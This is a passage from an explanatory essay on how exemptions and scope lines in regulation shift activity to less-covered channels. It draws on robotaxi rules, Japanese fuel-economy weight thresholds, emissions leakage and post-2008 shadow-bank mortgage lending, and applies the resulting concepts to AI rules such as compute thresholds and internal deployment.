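# How exemptions in regulation move risky activity: evidence from lending, drones and vehicles, applied to AI rules

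## What scope lines are and how activity moves around them

Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, both carry paying passengers through San Francisco, but only Waymo has to file data on its trips with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that licenses passenger carriers. According to Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla’s ‘Robotaxis’ Are More Like a Limo*, this is because California law doesn't count Tesla's cars as autonomous, since they still need a human driver who can take over at any time.

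A scope line is the boundary between what a rule covers and what it does not. Scope lines often come from definitions, such as California's definition of an "autonomous" vehicle. Others come from exemptions, which explicitly release a type of user, purpose, system or stage of work from some or all duties. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of how US agencies lift obligations, divides exemptions into carveouts, which are written into a rule and apply to anyone who fits the description, and dispensations, which an agency grants case by case.

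A regulator can release a firm from the same rule in either form. Zoox, another robotaxi company, runs a car with no windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer, and the CPUC granted it an exemption from inspection rules that list such equipment. A September 2026 proposal, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), would instead clarify that a carrier needs no exemption for equipment that state and federal law do not require on its vehicle. This would barely change Zoox's duties, but it would change the paperwork, which matters to anyone trying to measure exempt activity. A dispensation leaves a file with the agency, while a firm that falls outside a definition may leave no record.

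A channel is a legally distinct way of doing much the same thing. Bank loans and non-bank loans are two channels for borrowing, and cars with and without drivers are two channels for crossing town. Whether two channels do much the same thing is a matter of judgement, since some passengers care a lot whether the car has a driver.

Migration happens when activity moves to an uncovered or less covered channel because of the scope line. It is broader than regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a legal form mainly because it is regulated more lightly. Migration can happen without that motive, for instance when a rule makes the covered product more expensive and customers who have never heard of the rule buy the exempt product instead.

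### What a line can be drawn by

Some lines depend on who is acting. The US Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, applies to many federal employees but not to those of the intelligence agencies, who have a separate statute (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

Scope lines can also depend on purpose or sector. California's charter-party rules, under which the CPUC licenses both limousine firms and robotaxis, apply to people who carry passengers by motor vehicle for compensation. They do not apply to a driver who takes a neighbour to the airport for free, even in the same car on the same road.

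A scope line based on type of system depends on what the system can do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. California treats a car as autonomous from Level 3 upward, where it can handle designated road conditions on its own. Tesla's system is at Level 2 and Waymo's is at Level 4.

Scope lines based on size use a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts more scrutiny on whoever exceeds it. For example, US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below the enterprise threshold of the Fair Labor Standards Act and escape its record-keeping duties. Most risks rise gradually, but duties can jump all at once at a threshold. This jump is called a notch, and it gives people a reason to stay just below the threshold. This shows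 up as bunching, an unusual number of products or firms just on the side with lighter duties. A threshold can also mark where a ban begins. California banned autonomous vehicles weighing over 10,001 pounds until April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026), so the same system could be legal in a van and illegal in a lorry.

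Some scope lines depend on the stage of work, separating research, internal use and sale. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) lets operators test autonomous cars with passengers who pay no fare under its pilot programme, and lets them charge under its deployment programme. Pilot operators used to file a few totals each quarter, while deployment operators filed trip-by-trip records. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) added a size test, so a pilot operator that provides more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter now files the fuller reports too.

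The last kind of scope line is place. In August 2026 Nevada's transportation regulator authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous cars for paying passengers in Clark County during its first year, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). In neighbouring California, Tesla's paid rides have a driver.

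Lines also differ in who applies them. Sometimes a regulator decides before the activity starts, by granting or refusing a permit. Under self-classification, the regulated party decides which category it falls in, and the regulator may never check.

### Five responses to a line

A company on the covered side of a line can comply, as Waymo has. It holds the required permits, files the required reports and charges fares under the CPUC's autonomous-vehicle programme, and the CPUC approved a further filing from the company in August (CPUC, 2026).

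A firm can relabel an activity by changing its description or legal form without changing the activity itself. For example, a firm might keep calling its service a test after it has finished testing.

A firm can redesign its product so that it really does belong in the lighter category. US medical devices offer a plausible case. The Food and Drug Administration has a fast-track route, known as 510(k), for devices "substantially equivalent" to one already approved. A manufacturer might drop a novel feature to qualify. Patients would then get a different device, and whether it is safer depends on the feature that was dropped.

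It can relocate, doing the same thing where the rule does not apply. Or it can stop.

Relabelling, redesigning or relocating an activity counts as migration if the scope line is the reason for the change and the new channel is less covered than the old one. Complying or stopping does not count. But if a bank stops making a class of loans and its borrowers go to a non-bank lender, the lending has migrated. Measuring migration means tracking the activity, because a tally of what each firm did can miss most of the movement.

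Migration, as defined here, isn't necessarily harmful. A manufacturer that makes a drone lighter to get under a weight limit has migrated, but the lighter drone also does less damage when it falls. Relabelling is the worrying case, because the duties disappear while the risk stays the same. The less regulated route usually has a drawback too. The CPUC told ABC7 News (*Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*) that Tesla may expand its Bay Area service only in non-autonomous vehicles with human drivers, so Tesla pays a driver for every car.

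Companies can also try to influence where the scope line is drawn, without changing their own activity. In a February filing, Tesla (2026) agreed with the ride-hailing company Lyft that cars with Level 2 systems "should remain outside the scope" of the CPUC's autonomous-vehicle programmes, but said it did not oppose reasonable regulation of those cars in a separate proceeding.

### Why growth on the exempt side does not prove migration

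An exempt channel that grows after a rule takes effect might have grown anyway, so the growth alone doesn't show that the rule pushed activity there. An invented example shows how far these two explanations can differ.

Suppose licensed and unlicensed lenders each make 100 loans a month, and a new rule then puts duties on the licensed ones. A year later the unlicensed lenders make 160 loans a month and the licensed ones 90. In a neighbouring state with no such rule, both kinds of lender grew by 40 percent over the same year. On that basis, each group would have reached 140 without the rule. So 40 of the unlicensed lenders' 60 extra loans are ordinary growth, and only 20 moved from licensed lenders. The licensed lenders are 50 loans short of 140, and the 30 that did not move to unlicensed lenders either were never made or were made somewhere the count does not cover.

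Migration is the exempt activity that took place minus the exempt activity that would have taken place without the line. Researchers can't observe the second quantity, so they have to estimate it from a neighbouring state, an unaffected product or the trend before the rule. Any error in that estimate carries over into the estimate of migration.

New technologies make it even harder to tell whether an exemption caused an increase in activity, because they ordinarily grow so fast. Driverless passenger service in California, all of it covered by the CPUC's rules, averaged under 10,000 miles per three-month reporting period before December 2022. The CPUC recorded more than two million miles in the period that ended in May 2024. If an exempt service had grown two-hundredfold over those months, someone would surely have attributed the growth to the exemption.

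Alternatively, the lawmaker may have wanted the activity on the exempt side. This is intended sorting, and small-firm exemptions are the usual example. Bommasani and colleagues argue that if a policy aims to encourage start-ups, shielding them with a headcount or revenue threshold may be appropriate. Similarly, the CPUC said its 300-trip allowance was meant to spare early-stage operators while they test on a small scale. A start-up that carries 200 test passengers in a quarter and files a short report is using the allowance as the agency intended, but an established operator that parks its fleet in the last week of the quarter to stay at 300 trips is not, though the two would look much alike in the CPUC's data.

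Activity counts as migration rather than ordinary growth if it would not be there without the line. Intended sorting is defined by the lawmaker's purpose, so it can overlap with migration. For example, a lawmaker might put heavy duties on large drones in the hope that manufacturers will build small ones. If they do, the line has caused the shift, as the lawmaker intended. One has to know what the line was for before calling such a movement a failure.

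In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships' discharges from water-pollution requirements because, as an official later put it, the agency did not think the area important at the time. For decades afterwards, ships released ballast water into the Great Lakes and brought in zebra mussels, which clog drainage pipes and do millions of dollars of damage a year. Coglianese and colleagues use the case to show how much harm an exemption can do. It does show that, but it is not evidence that activity migrated, because a ship that had always sailed up the Saint Lawrence could carry mussels into the lakes without its owner changing anything in response to the exemption.

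Harm figures from the exempt side need similar care. Of all recalls of high-risk medical devices in the United States between 2005 and 2009, 70 percent involved products that had come through the 510(k) route. That may reflect badly on the route, but the figure means little without the share of high-risk devices that took that route. It also doesn't show how many manufacturers would have gone through full review if the route had not existed.

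### Terms for artificial intelligence

AI laws attach duties to several kinds of object, and the most basic distinction is between a model and a system. A model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that training has adjusted until the network produces useful outputs. A system is a product built on a model by adding an interface, instructions, filters and sometimes access to other software. For example, a bank's customer-service assistant is a system that might run on Meta's model Llama 3.3. Thousands of systems can use the same model, and their makers may have no contact with its developer, so rules about models and rules about systems put duties on different firms. Companies also modify each other's models, and lawmakers then have to decide whether a company that modifies a model also counts as a developer.

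The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many products. American writers more often call this a "foundation model."

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Llama 3.3 or DeepSeek-R1, though its developer may withhold other things, such as the training data. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and lets customers reach the model through a service, so it can see how they use it. The developer of an open-weight model may be poorly placed to track its effects, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest getting download and usage figures from the companies that host such models.

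Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which AI policy documents usually abbreviate as FLOP. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of the Biden administration, since rescinded, had one of 10²⁶. A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be over the European threshold and under the American one. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability or risk, which are harder to measure. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, while test results come only after development and user numbers only after release. But this also lets developers plan a training run to stay under a threshold.

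Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that built it. A laboratory might have a new model write and test code for its own engineers for months before selling access, or never sell access at all. A duty that begins at sale would not cover any of that use. A research exemption frees research, testing or development work from duties. Developing a model is hard to distinguish from using it when engineers use the model to build its successor.

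## What economic and legal theory predicts

### When a firm moves

A rule gives a firm a reason to move to a less regulated channel if moving would cost less than complying. Moving has a switching cost, s, such as legal fees, new contracts or a redesigned product. It can also mean lost value, v, which is whatever the firm or its customers liked about the old channel and can't get in the new one. If b is the compliance burden the firm escapes, the firm moves when s + v < b.

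In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), the law professor Victor Fleischer gave the legal version of this condition: restructuring a deal to escape a rule is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the increase in transaction costs. He looked for gaps between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment, which let the parties escape the rule while doing much the same business. In one example, retold by Pollman in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019), a company that would be easiest to govern as a Delaware corporation incorporates in Bermuda to save tax.

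Gaps between laws are common, so Pollman asks why firms don't exploit more of them. Fleischer listed five constraints: anti-avoidance rules, transaction costs, lawyers' concern for their professional reputation, their ethics, and the political capital a company uses to get a deal approved. Fleischer thought reputation and ethics were often "almost trivial" constraints in practice. Pollman adds public disapproval to the list. In 2017 London's transport regulator refused Uber a new licence, partly because Uber companies had used a software tool to evade enforcement elsewhere. Uber got a licence back on appeal in 2018, after agreeing to share traffic data and accept an independent board for its British operations.

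Pollman also points out that laws come in bundles. A company that wants a country's low taxes but not its strict privacy law has to rearrange its business to separate the two. Facebook had managed the data of 1.5 billion users from Ireland, where corporate taxes are low. When stricter EU privacy rules were about to take effect, it moved responsibility for those users to its US headquarters.

When a design that avoids a law makes a product worse, developers may return to a more legally exposed design and look for another way around the law, as happened with music-sharing software. The designers of Gnutella tried to avoid the legal problems that brought down Napster, an earlier service, by building a network with virtually no intermediaries, so there was no central operator to sue. But the network was unstable and performed poorly. Kazaa's founders restored some hierarchy to make their software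 work better, faced litigation in the Netherlands, and sold the application to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law.

### Why the incentive persists

Arbitrage in financial markets tends to close price gaps, because traders buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the two prices meet. Partnoy (2019) explains in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory arbitrage doesn't close the gap, because the gap comes from a difference in rules and lasts as long as that difference does. When one lender uses an exemption, the exemption is no less valuable to the next lender.

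In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the economist Charles Goodhart argued that effective regulation penalises firms inside the regulatory boundary relative to those just outside, so business flows outward. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report he co-wrote after the 2007 crash, explains how this happens. Effective rules usually lower returns inside the boundary, so customers and investors switch to substitutes outside it. Regulated firms then open connected businesses outside to win back some of that trade. Before 2007, banks did this with structured investment vehicles, companies that held securities off the banks' balance sheets.

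The flow reverses in a crisis. Depositors and creditors move their money from unprotected firms to protected ones, which forces the unprotected firms to sell assets in a hurry and deepens the crisis. So the boundary can cause harm both by moving business out in good years and by moving it back all at once.

The report argues that banning links between regulated and unregulated firms would not be an easy fix, because foreign banks could still supply the unregulated firms and hedge funds could set up a central institution to lend to them. It also rejects abolishing the boundary, because regulating no financial firm would have politically unacceptable results and regulating all of them alike would not fit a market economy. It advises putting the boundary where customers are unlikely to switch between the two sides (where v is high in the moving condition). For hedge funds, it suggests high minimum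 investments, so that ordinary savers don't use the funds in place of bank accounts.

Regulators can also extend the boundary to cover business that has moved outside it. In the early 1970s, British "fringe banks" outside the official controls financed much of the property market, and they collapsed with it in 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue for the sounder ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended the boundary to all banks. Natural experiments in lending are the best tests of Goodhart's argument.

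### Thresholds and bunching

At a notch, the moving condition predicts which firms will move. Suppose a reporting duty costs 120 a year and applies to firms with more than 50 employees, and a firm loses 20 in yearly profit for each employee it does without. A firm that would otherwise employ 53 people gives up 60 by stopping at 50 and avoids the cost of 120. A firm that would otherwise employ 60 people would give up 200, so it stays large and complies. The break-even size is 56, so a chart of firm sizes should have a spike at 50 and a gap from 51 to 55.

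*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the methods economists use to study such spikes, distinguishes a notch from a kink, where only the slope changes. An income tax has a kink if a higher rate applies to each extra pound above a threshold, and a notch if crossing the threshold raises the tax on the whole income. A taxpayer slightly over a kink loses very little, and the same is true when duties rise in grades.

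The spike is easy to see on a chart, but estimating its size requires estimating how many firms would have been at that point without the threshold. Ito and Sallee (2014) did this for cars in Japan in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car gets heavier. Under the older of the two standards they studied, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre at a weight of 1,520 kilograms. Ito and Sallee call such a rule attribute-based because it regulates one characteristic, fuel economy, with a target that depends on another, weight.

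They sorted the models on sale from 2001 to 2008 into 10-kilogram weight bins and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each bin, leaving out the bins at the thresholds. The height of the curve at a threshold was their first estimate of how many models would have been there anyway. This estimate was too low because the extra models at the threshold had come from lower weights, leaving fewer models in those bins. They corrected for this by raising the curve until its total matched the number of models on the market.

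At 1,520 kilograms, Ito and Sallee found 285 more models than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number, and the makers had added about 115 kilograms to each. Across all the thresholds, the rule had made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Ito and Sallee assumed that no model had moved up more than one step, so the true increase may be larger.

In 2009 the Japanese government introduced a new standard with different weight thresholds, and the spikes moved to the new thresholds. The rule probably caused the spikes, because other causes, such as a liking for round numbers, would not easily explain the move.

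Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the rule, and they are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee's rough estimate of the safety cost is $1 billion a year, or about a hundred extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

The weight steps were meant to lower total costs by making each extra unit of improvement cost every maker about the same. A flat standard requires much more improvement from the maker of a large car than from the maker of a small one. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a flat standard without trading, even though the added weight cancelled part of the gain. Letting makers trade compliance credits also evens out their costs, without rewarding weight. Exemptions for small firms involve the same trade-off, because they spare the firms that would find compliance hardest but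 also reward staying small.

Bunching at a threshold is a limited measure of how readily firms respond. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues show in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that the amount of bunching can't reveal how strongly people respond to tax without assumptions about how they differ from one another. A large spike could come from very responsive taxpayers, or from many who would have been near the threshold anyway. Predicting the effect of a higher threshold or a heavier duty therefore requires more information than the size of the spike.

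Looking for bunching at a size limit also misses firms that avoid a rule in other ways. Ito and Sallee cite a study by Sneeringer and Key in which livestock farms shrank to stay under a federal size limit. They also cite work by Becker and Henderson on the US Clean Air Act, which is stricter in polluted counties and exempts small firms. Becker and Henderson found that firms moved to counties where the strict rules did not apply, but found no evidence that firms manipulated their size.

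### When customers do the moving

A pollution rule that covers only some producers raises their costs, so customers switch to exempt rivals, which then produce and pollute more. Environmental economists call this migration "leakage". *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2007) defines it as the exempt firms' emissions under the rule minus what they would have emitted without it.

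Fowlie models an industry with a few large producers, where regulated firms must buy a permit for each unit of pollution. Leakage is then

L = τ × N₁ × N₀ × e₁ × e₀ / ((N + 1) × b)

where τ is the permit price, N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of regulated and exempt firms, N is the total, and e₁ and e₀ are their average emissions per unit of output. The b here is not the compliance burden. It measures how far the price falls when the industry sells one more unit, so a small b means that customers are very sensitive to price. Leakage rises with the permit price, with the pollution rate on either side, and with customers' sensitivity to price.

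The same equations give the share of the regulated firms' cuts that leakage cancels. If all the regulated firms pollute at the same rate, this share is N₀/(N₀ + 1) multiplied by e₀/e₁. With four exempt firms, leakage cancels 80 percent of the cuts if they pollute at the same rate as the regulated firms, and 40 percent if they pollute at half that rate. If they pollute at twice the rate, the share is 160 percent and the rule increases total pollution. These shares are high partly because the regulated firms in the model can cut emissions only by producing less, whereas a firm that could fit a filter would lose fewer sales.

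Fowlie also simulated a limit on greenhouse gases from California's electricity, using data on the state's power industry. In the simulation, a rule that exempted out-of-state generators cut emissions by about 3 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent for a rule that covered all generators. Extra pollution from the exempt generators cancelled 62 to 65 percent of the cuts made by the regulated ones. In a later version of the paper, Fowlie (2008) estimated that each ton avoided cost more than twice as much with the exemption as with full coverage.

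Partial coverage can still be better than full coverage. Large producers with market power hold back output to keep prices up, so less efficient rivals make some of what the large producers could have made more cheaply. If the exempt firms are the efficient ones, a partial rule moves production towards them, and the savings in production costs can outweigh the harm from extra pollution. If the regulated firms are the efficient ones, the rule moves production away from them and makes the inefficiency worse.

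### Whether harm rises or falls

Migration can leave the public better or worse off than having no rule at all. Let m be the share of activity that moves, r₀ the risk from each firm before the rule, r_c the risk from a firm that stays and complies, and r_u the risk from a firm that moves to the exempt channel. The average change in harm per firm is

(1 − m)(r_c − r₀) + m(r_u − r₀)

A rule's effect on total risk combines the improvement among firms that stay with the change among firms that move. In an invented example, each firm carries a risk of 10 before the rule, 6 if it stays and complies, and 12 if it moves to the exempt channel. Risk might rise after a move because the exempt channel has weaker supervision or because nobody there has to report problems. Firms' switching costs, including any lost value, are spread evenly from 0 to 200, so half the firms could switch for less than 100.

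At a compliance burden of 120, the 60 percent of firms whose switching cost is below 120 move. Risk falls by 4 at each firm that stays and rises by 2 at each firm that moves. The average change is 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so harm falls slightly. At a burden of 160, 80 percent of firms move and the average change is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = +0.8, so the rule increases harm overall. The average change is zero at a burden of about 133, when two thirds of the firms move.

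Suppose the exempt channel has a risk of 3 rather than 12, which makes it safer than the old channel. This might happen if an exemption for light drones leads manufacturers to build lighter drones. Each firm that moves then lowers its risk by 7, more than the 4 it would achieve by complying.

| Compliance burden | Share that moves | Change in harm if exempt risk is 12 | Change in harm if exempt risk is 3 |
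|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | −2.2 | −4.9 |
| 120 | 60% | −0.4 | −5.8 |
| 160 | 80% | +0.8 | −6.4 |

In the table, the risk of complying firms stays at 6, although a heavier burden would usually buy more safety. This matters less when most firms move. With exempt risk at 12 and 80 percent of firms moving, the rule would have to cut the risk of complying firms from 10 to zero to match the −0.4 achieved with a burden of 120. A lighter rule with a burden of 60 would do better than either, with a change of −0.8, even if it cut the risk of complying firms only to 8.

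Some of the formula's simplifications could bias the answer. It assumes that no firm stops the activity, although stopping would remove the risk. It also gives every firm the same starting risk. If riskier firms face heavier burdens, they will be the most likely to leave, and the firms that remain may have had little risk to remove. According to Goodhart's argument about crises, r_u can also be low for years and then jump.

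Even r_c can be misleading if the covered and exempt firms have the same owner. *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, a study of US banking groups, found that after capital rules tightened in 2015, the groups moved equity from lightly regulated affiliates into their banks. This made the banks look safer but left each group's total equity unchanged.

### Partial coverage or none

The theory doesn't fix the size of m, which depends on how costs and preferences are spread across firms and customers. This spread varies widely between industries. Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues (2021) found that US banks moved up to 60 percent of their over-the-counter derivatives business abroad after the United States reformed that market before other countries did. Banks trade these contracts, such as bets on interest rates, privately instead of on an exchange, and can book them through a foreign subsidiary.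 A Japanese carmaker has to redesign the car, and only a tenth of Japanese models responded. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative leakage rate for European steel of 25 to 30 percent or much higher, unless environmental efficiency improves.

Risk is usually harder to measure in the exempt channel, because the exemption often removes the necessary reports. The assessment also depends on whose risk is counted. According to the report that Goodhart co-wrote, British regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the London office project, because the losses would fall elsewhere. Gandré and colleagues conclude that the shift in derivatives raised global risk, because the activity moved to countries less prepared to monitor it.

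Migration alone does not defeat the purpose of a partial rule, though critics sometimes argue as if it does. If firms carry the same risk after moving as they did before the rule, the second part of the formula is zero, and the rule reduces harm as long as some firms stay and become safer. The rule can increase harm only if moving makes firms riskier than they were before it, and enough of them move. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* similarly accepts that business will flow out but denies that this makes regulation "a waste of time", because the purpose of regulation is to stop key institutions from failing, and someone else can make the risky loan. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, blames some of the fatalism about migration on the term "regulatory arbitrage", which commentators now apply to almost any legal avoidance.

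The better objection to partial coverage is its cost. In the invented example with a burden of 120 and an exempt risk of 12, firms that stay pay 120 each and firms that move pay an average of 60. The average across the industry is 84 per firm and harm falls by 0.4, so each unit of harm avoided costs 210. If no firm could move, every firm would pay 120 and harm would fall by 4, at a cost of 30 per unit. A partial rule like this still leaves less harm than no rule, but if the public will tolerate only so much regulation, a regulator might do better to choose another rule.

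## Natural experiments in lending

Goodhart's boundary argument predicts that rules on banks push lending to other firms, but it gives no estimate of how much. US mortgages after the 2008 crisis are a good place to measure this, because the new rules affected some counties more than others and both kinds of lender report their loans under the same disclosure law.

### Who made the mortgages

A shadow bank is a lender that does not take deposits and so falls outside most banking regulation. Quicken Loans, the third largest US mortgage lender in 2015, was one. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) studied why such lenders grew so quickly after the financial crisis. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the final version in 2018.

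Their main source was the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. These records cover the vast majority of US mortgage applications and show who made each loan, where, and whether the lender sold it within the year. They added loan-level data from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy ordinary mortgages from lenders, and from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with weak credit and small down payments. They then classified lenders by hand until they had covered 80 percent of 2010 lending by value.

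Non-banks made about 30 percent of US mortgages in 2007 and 50 percent in 2015. Their share of FHA loans rose from about 45 to 75 percent. By 2015 a quarter of non-bank lending came from "fintech" lenders, whose application process was almost entirely online.

Some of this growth was recovery. Goldman Sachs put the non-bank share among the top 20 lenders at roughly 30 percent in 2004 to 2006. Many non-banks then failed when investors stopped buying the riskier loans they specialised in, and their share among the 50 largest lenders fell to roughly 15 percent. Growth measured from that low is larger than growth measured from before the slump.

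### Comparing counties

Buchak and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places that a rule hit hard with the change over the same years in places it hit lightly. Anything that affected every place equally, such as a fall in interest rates, cancels out.

The new rules were national, so the differences had to come from the banks. Each bank carried its own burden, and each county had its own mix of banks. The exposure of county c was

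E_c = Σ_b (w_bc × B_b)

where B_b is the burden on bank b and w_bc is that bank's share of the county's mortgage lending in 2008. If a bank with 60 percent of a county's lending raised its capital ratio by 10 points, and a bank with the other 40 percent raised it by 5, the county scored 8.

They did this for four burdens. The first was capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, which banks had to build up after the crisis. The second was a change in Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, that made it more expensive for banks to hold mortgage servicing rights. These rights entitle a firm to collect payments on a loan for a fee, even if someone else owns the loan. The third was lawsuits over conduct around the crisis, and 98 percent of the large settlements the researchers found were against banks. The fourth came in 2011, when Congress's post-crisis reforms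 closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for laxity and had advertised it to attract lenders, and stricter agencies took over its lenders.

| Burden on banks | What made a county more exposed | Extra rise in non-bank share | Extra rise in non-bank lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | Its banks raised their capital ratios more | 3.4 points | 3.4% |
| Mortgage servicing rights | Its banks had more of these rights relative to capital | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
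| Lawsuits | Its banks paid larger settlements | 2.0 points | 6.5% |
| Change of supervisor | More of its lending was under the closed agency | 1.2 points | 5.2% |

Each figure is the difference over 2008 to 2015 associated with one standard deviation more exposure. The last column is a percentage of the county's total lending in 2008. For comparison, the average rise was roughly 20 percentage points in share and 27 percent in lending.

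The non-bank share of lending can rise without any migration if banks lend less and non-banks lend the same amount. The lending column matters because it shows that non-banks lent more where banks were under more pressure.

The timing fits too. The non-bank share jumped in 2011 in the counties most exposed to the closed agency, and in 2013, when US regulators finalised the servicing rule, in the counties most exposed to that rule. For capital, which has no single date, Buchak and colleagues found that banks' losses between 2006 and 2008 predicted the later growth of non-banks. This is weaker than the timing evidence, because a county whose banks lost heavily probably had a bad housing crash, which could have sent its borrowers to non-banks for other reasons.

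The county comparison can't measure total migration. If a rule had pushed 10 points of lending out of the banks equally in every county, the comparison would have shown no effect. The four effects also can't be added together, since the same banks may have been weak on several measures.

### How the model separates regulation from technology

To estimate the total, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, online non-banks and other non-banks compete. Borrowers care about the interest rate and the quality of service, and a bank can lend to only a fraction γ of the borrowers who would otherwise have chosen it. The model sets γ to 1 in 2008, and a lower γ in later years means a heavier regulatory burden.

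Online lenders and other non-banks face the same rules, so if online lenders gain market share relative to other non-banks without cutting their rates, the model attributes the gain to better technology. It estimates the effect of regulation by comparing banks with non-banks that are not online. The model assumes that the difference in service between these two groups did not change after 2008, so if banks lose share while relative rates stay the same, it attributes the loss to regulation, represented by γ. For example, if a typical bank had twice the market share of a typical non-bank in 2008 and an equal share in 2015, at the same relative rates, then γ has fallen to 0.5.

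The researchers next ran the model with either technology or regulation held fixed. With technology held at its 2008 level, regulation raised the non-bank share by about 12 points. With regulation held fixed, technology raised it by about 6. The researchers therefore attributed roughly 60 percent of the 20-point rise to regulation and 30 percent to technology, which left about 2 points unexplained.

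The 60 percent is a residual. The model has no measure of rules, so anything else that made banks less willing or able to lend after 2008, including damaged reputations and changes of strategy, also lowers γ. But γ begins to fall after 2010, when the new rules were arriving, which supports the regulatory explanation. Chicago Booth Review's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* (2017) describes an earlier draft that attributed up to 55 percent to regulation and 35 percent to technology. That draft had non-banks growing from 14 to 38 percent of the market, so the split changed fairly little even though the underlying market shares changed a lot.

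Non-banks as a group charged within one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of what banks charged. Online non-banks charged about 13 basis points more than banks, which their customers seem to have paid for convenience. So regulation did not drive most borrowers away by making bank loans more expensive. In the model, borrowers left because banks stopped making some of the loans.

### Who carried the risk

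Non-banks hold almost none of the mortgages they make. Before the crisis they sold many to private investors, and after that market collapsed they came to depend on government support. By 2015 nearly half of their loans went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which cover investors' losses if a borrower defaults. Nearly 80 percent of online lenders' loans had some form of government guarantee.

The banking rules were partly meant to protect the public from banks' losses, but the public still bore risk when lending moved to other lenders. For loans that banks would have sold to Fannie Mae anyway, the guarantee is the same whoever makes the loan. If a bank would have kept the loan, the move may even have shifted default risk from the bank's shareholders to the guarantor.

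In the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac data, borrowers from non-banks were only about 0.02 percentage points more likely than borrowers from banks to fall seriously behind within two years. They were about 2 points more likely to repay early, against a base of 11 percent. Early repayment costs investors money but poses little danger to the public.

Buchak and colleagues caution against treating the shift as a failure, since non-banks do not fund themselves with insured deposits and may be safer originators for the banking system. But a lender that must sell its loans within weeks is in trouble when buyers disappear, as New Century was in 2007. This is Goodhart's point about crises, and data from 2010 to 2015 can't test it. In the net-harm formula, the risk in the exempt channel therefore looks about normal in good years but is unknown in bad ones.

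### Loans that stayed with the banks

Non-banks gained market share mainly in smaller mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy loans only up to a size limit, and lenders usually have to keep larger loans, called jumbo loans, on their own books. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* that non-banks gained 30 percentage points of market share in loans under the limit between 2008 and 2017, while banks kept about 80 percent or more of the jumbo market.

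The banks' share of loans jumps by 30 percentage points at the limit. If this were only because rich borrowers prefer banks, the share should rise gradually with the size of the loan. Banks with more capital also gain share at the limit from banks with less, although the same regulations apply to both. This is probably because a jumbo loan ties up the lender's money for years, and non-banks don't have that money.

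The 2022 paper also describes how a bank that is short of capital behaves more like a non-bank, keeping fewer loans and selling more. In its simulation, raising capital requirements to 9 percent cuts the lending that banks keep on their books by 88 percent, but banks' total lending by only 25 percent and total mortgage lending by 10 percent. Most of the adjustment therefore happens without a borrower changing lender, and a study that counted only loans made by non-banks would miss it.

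The evidence on other kinds of lending is mixed. Seru, one of the same researchers, reviewed it in a 2019 lecture, *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*. Non-banks' share of funding for large corporate loans rose from about 20 percent in 1992 to 70 percent in 2014, and a study by Irani and colleagues linked part of the rise to capital rules, although much of that period preceded the crisis. Tang (2018) studied the effect of a 2010 accounting change that forced banks to bring loans back onto their balance sheets. In the affected counties, applications to LendingClub, which matches borrowers with investors online, rose by 25 percent, or 0.07 applications per thousand inhabitants. In Europe, where regulators had also tightened the rules on banks, online lenders had taken very little of the retail banking market by 2019, partly because they lacked the banks' data on customers'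 transactions.

### Trying to reverse the flow

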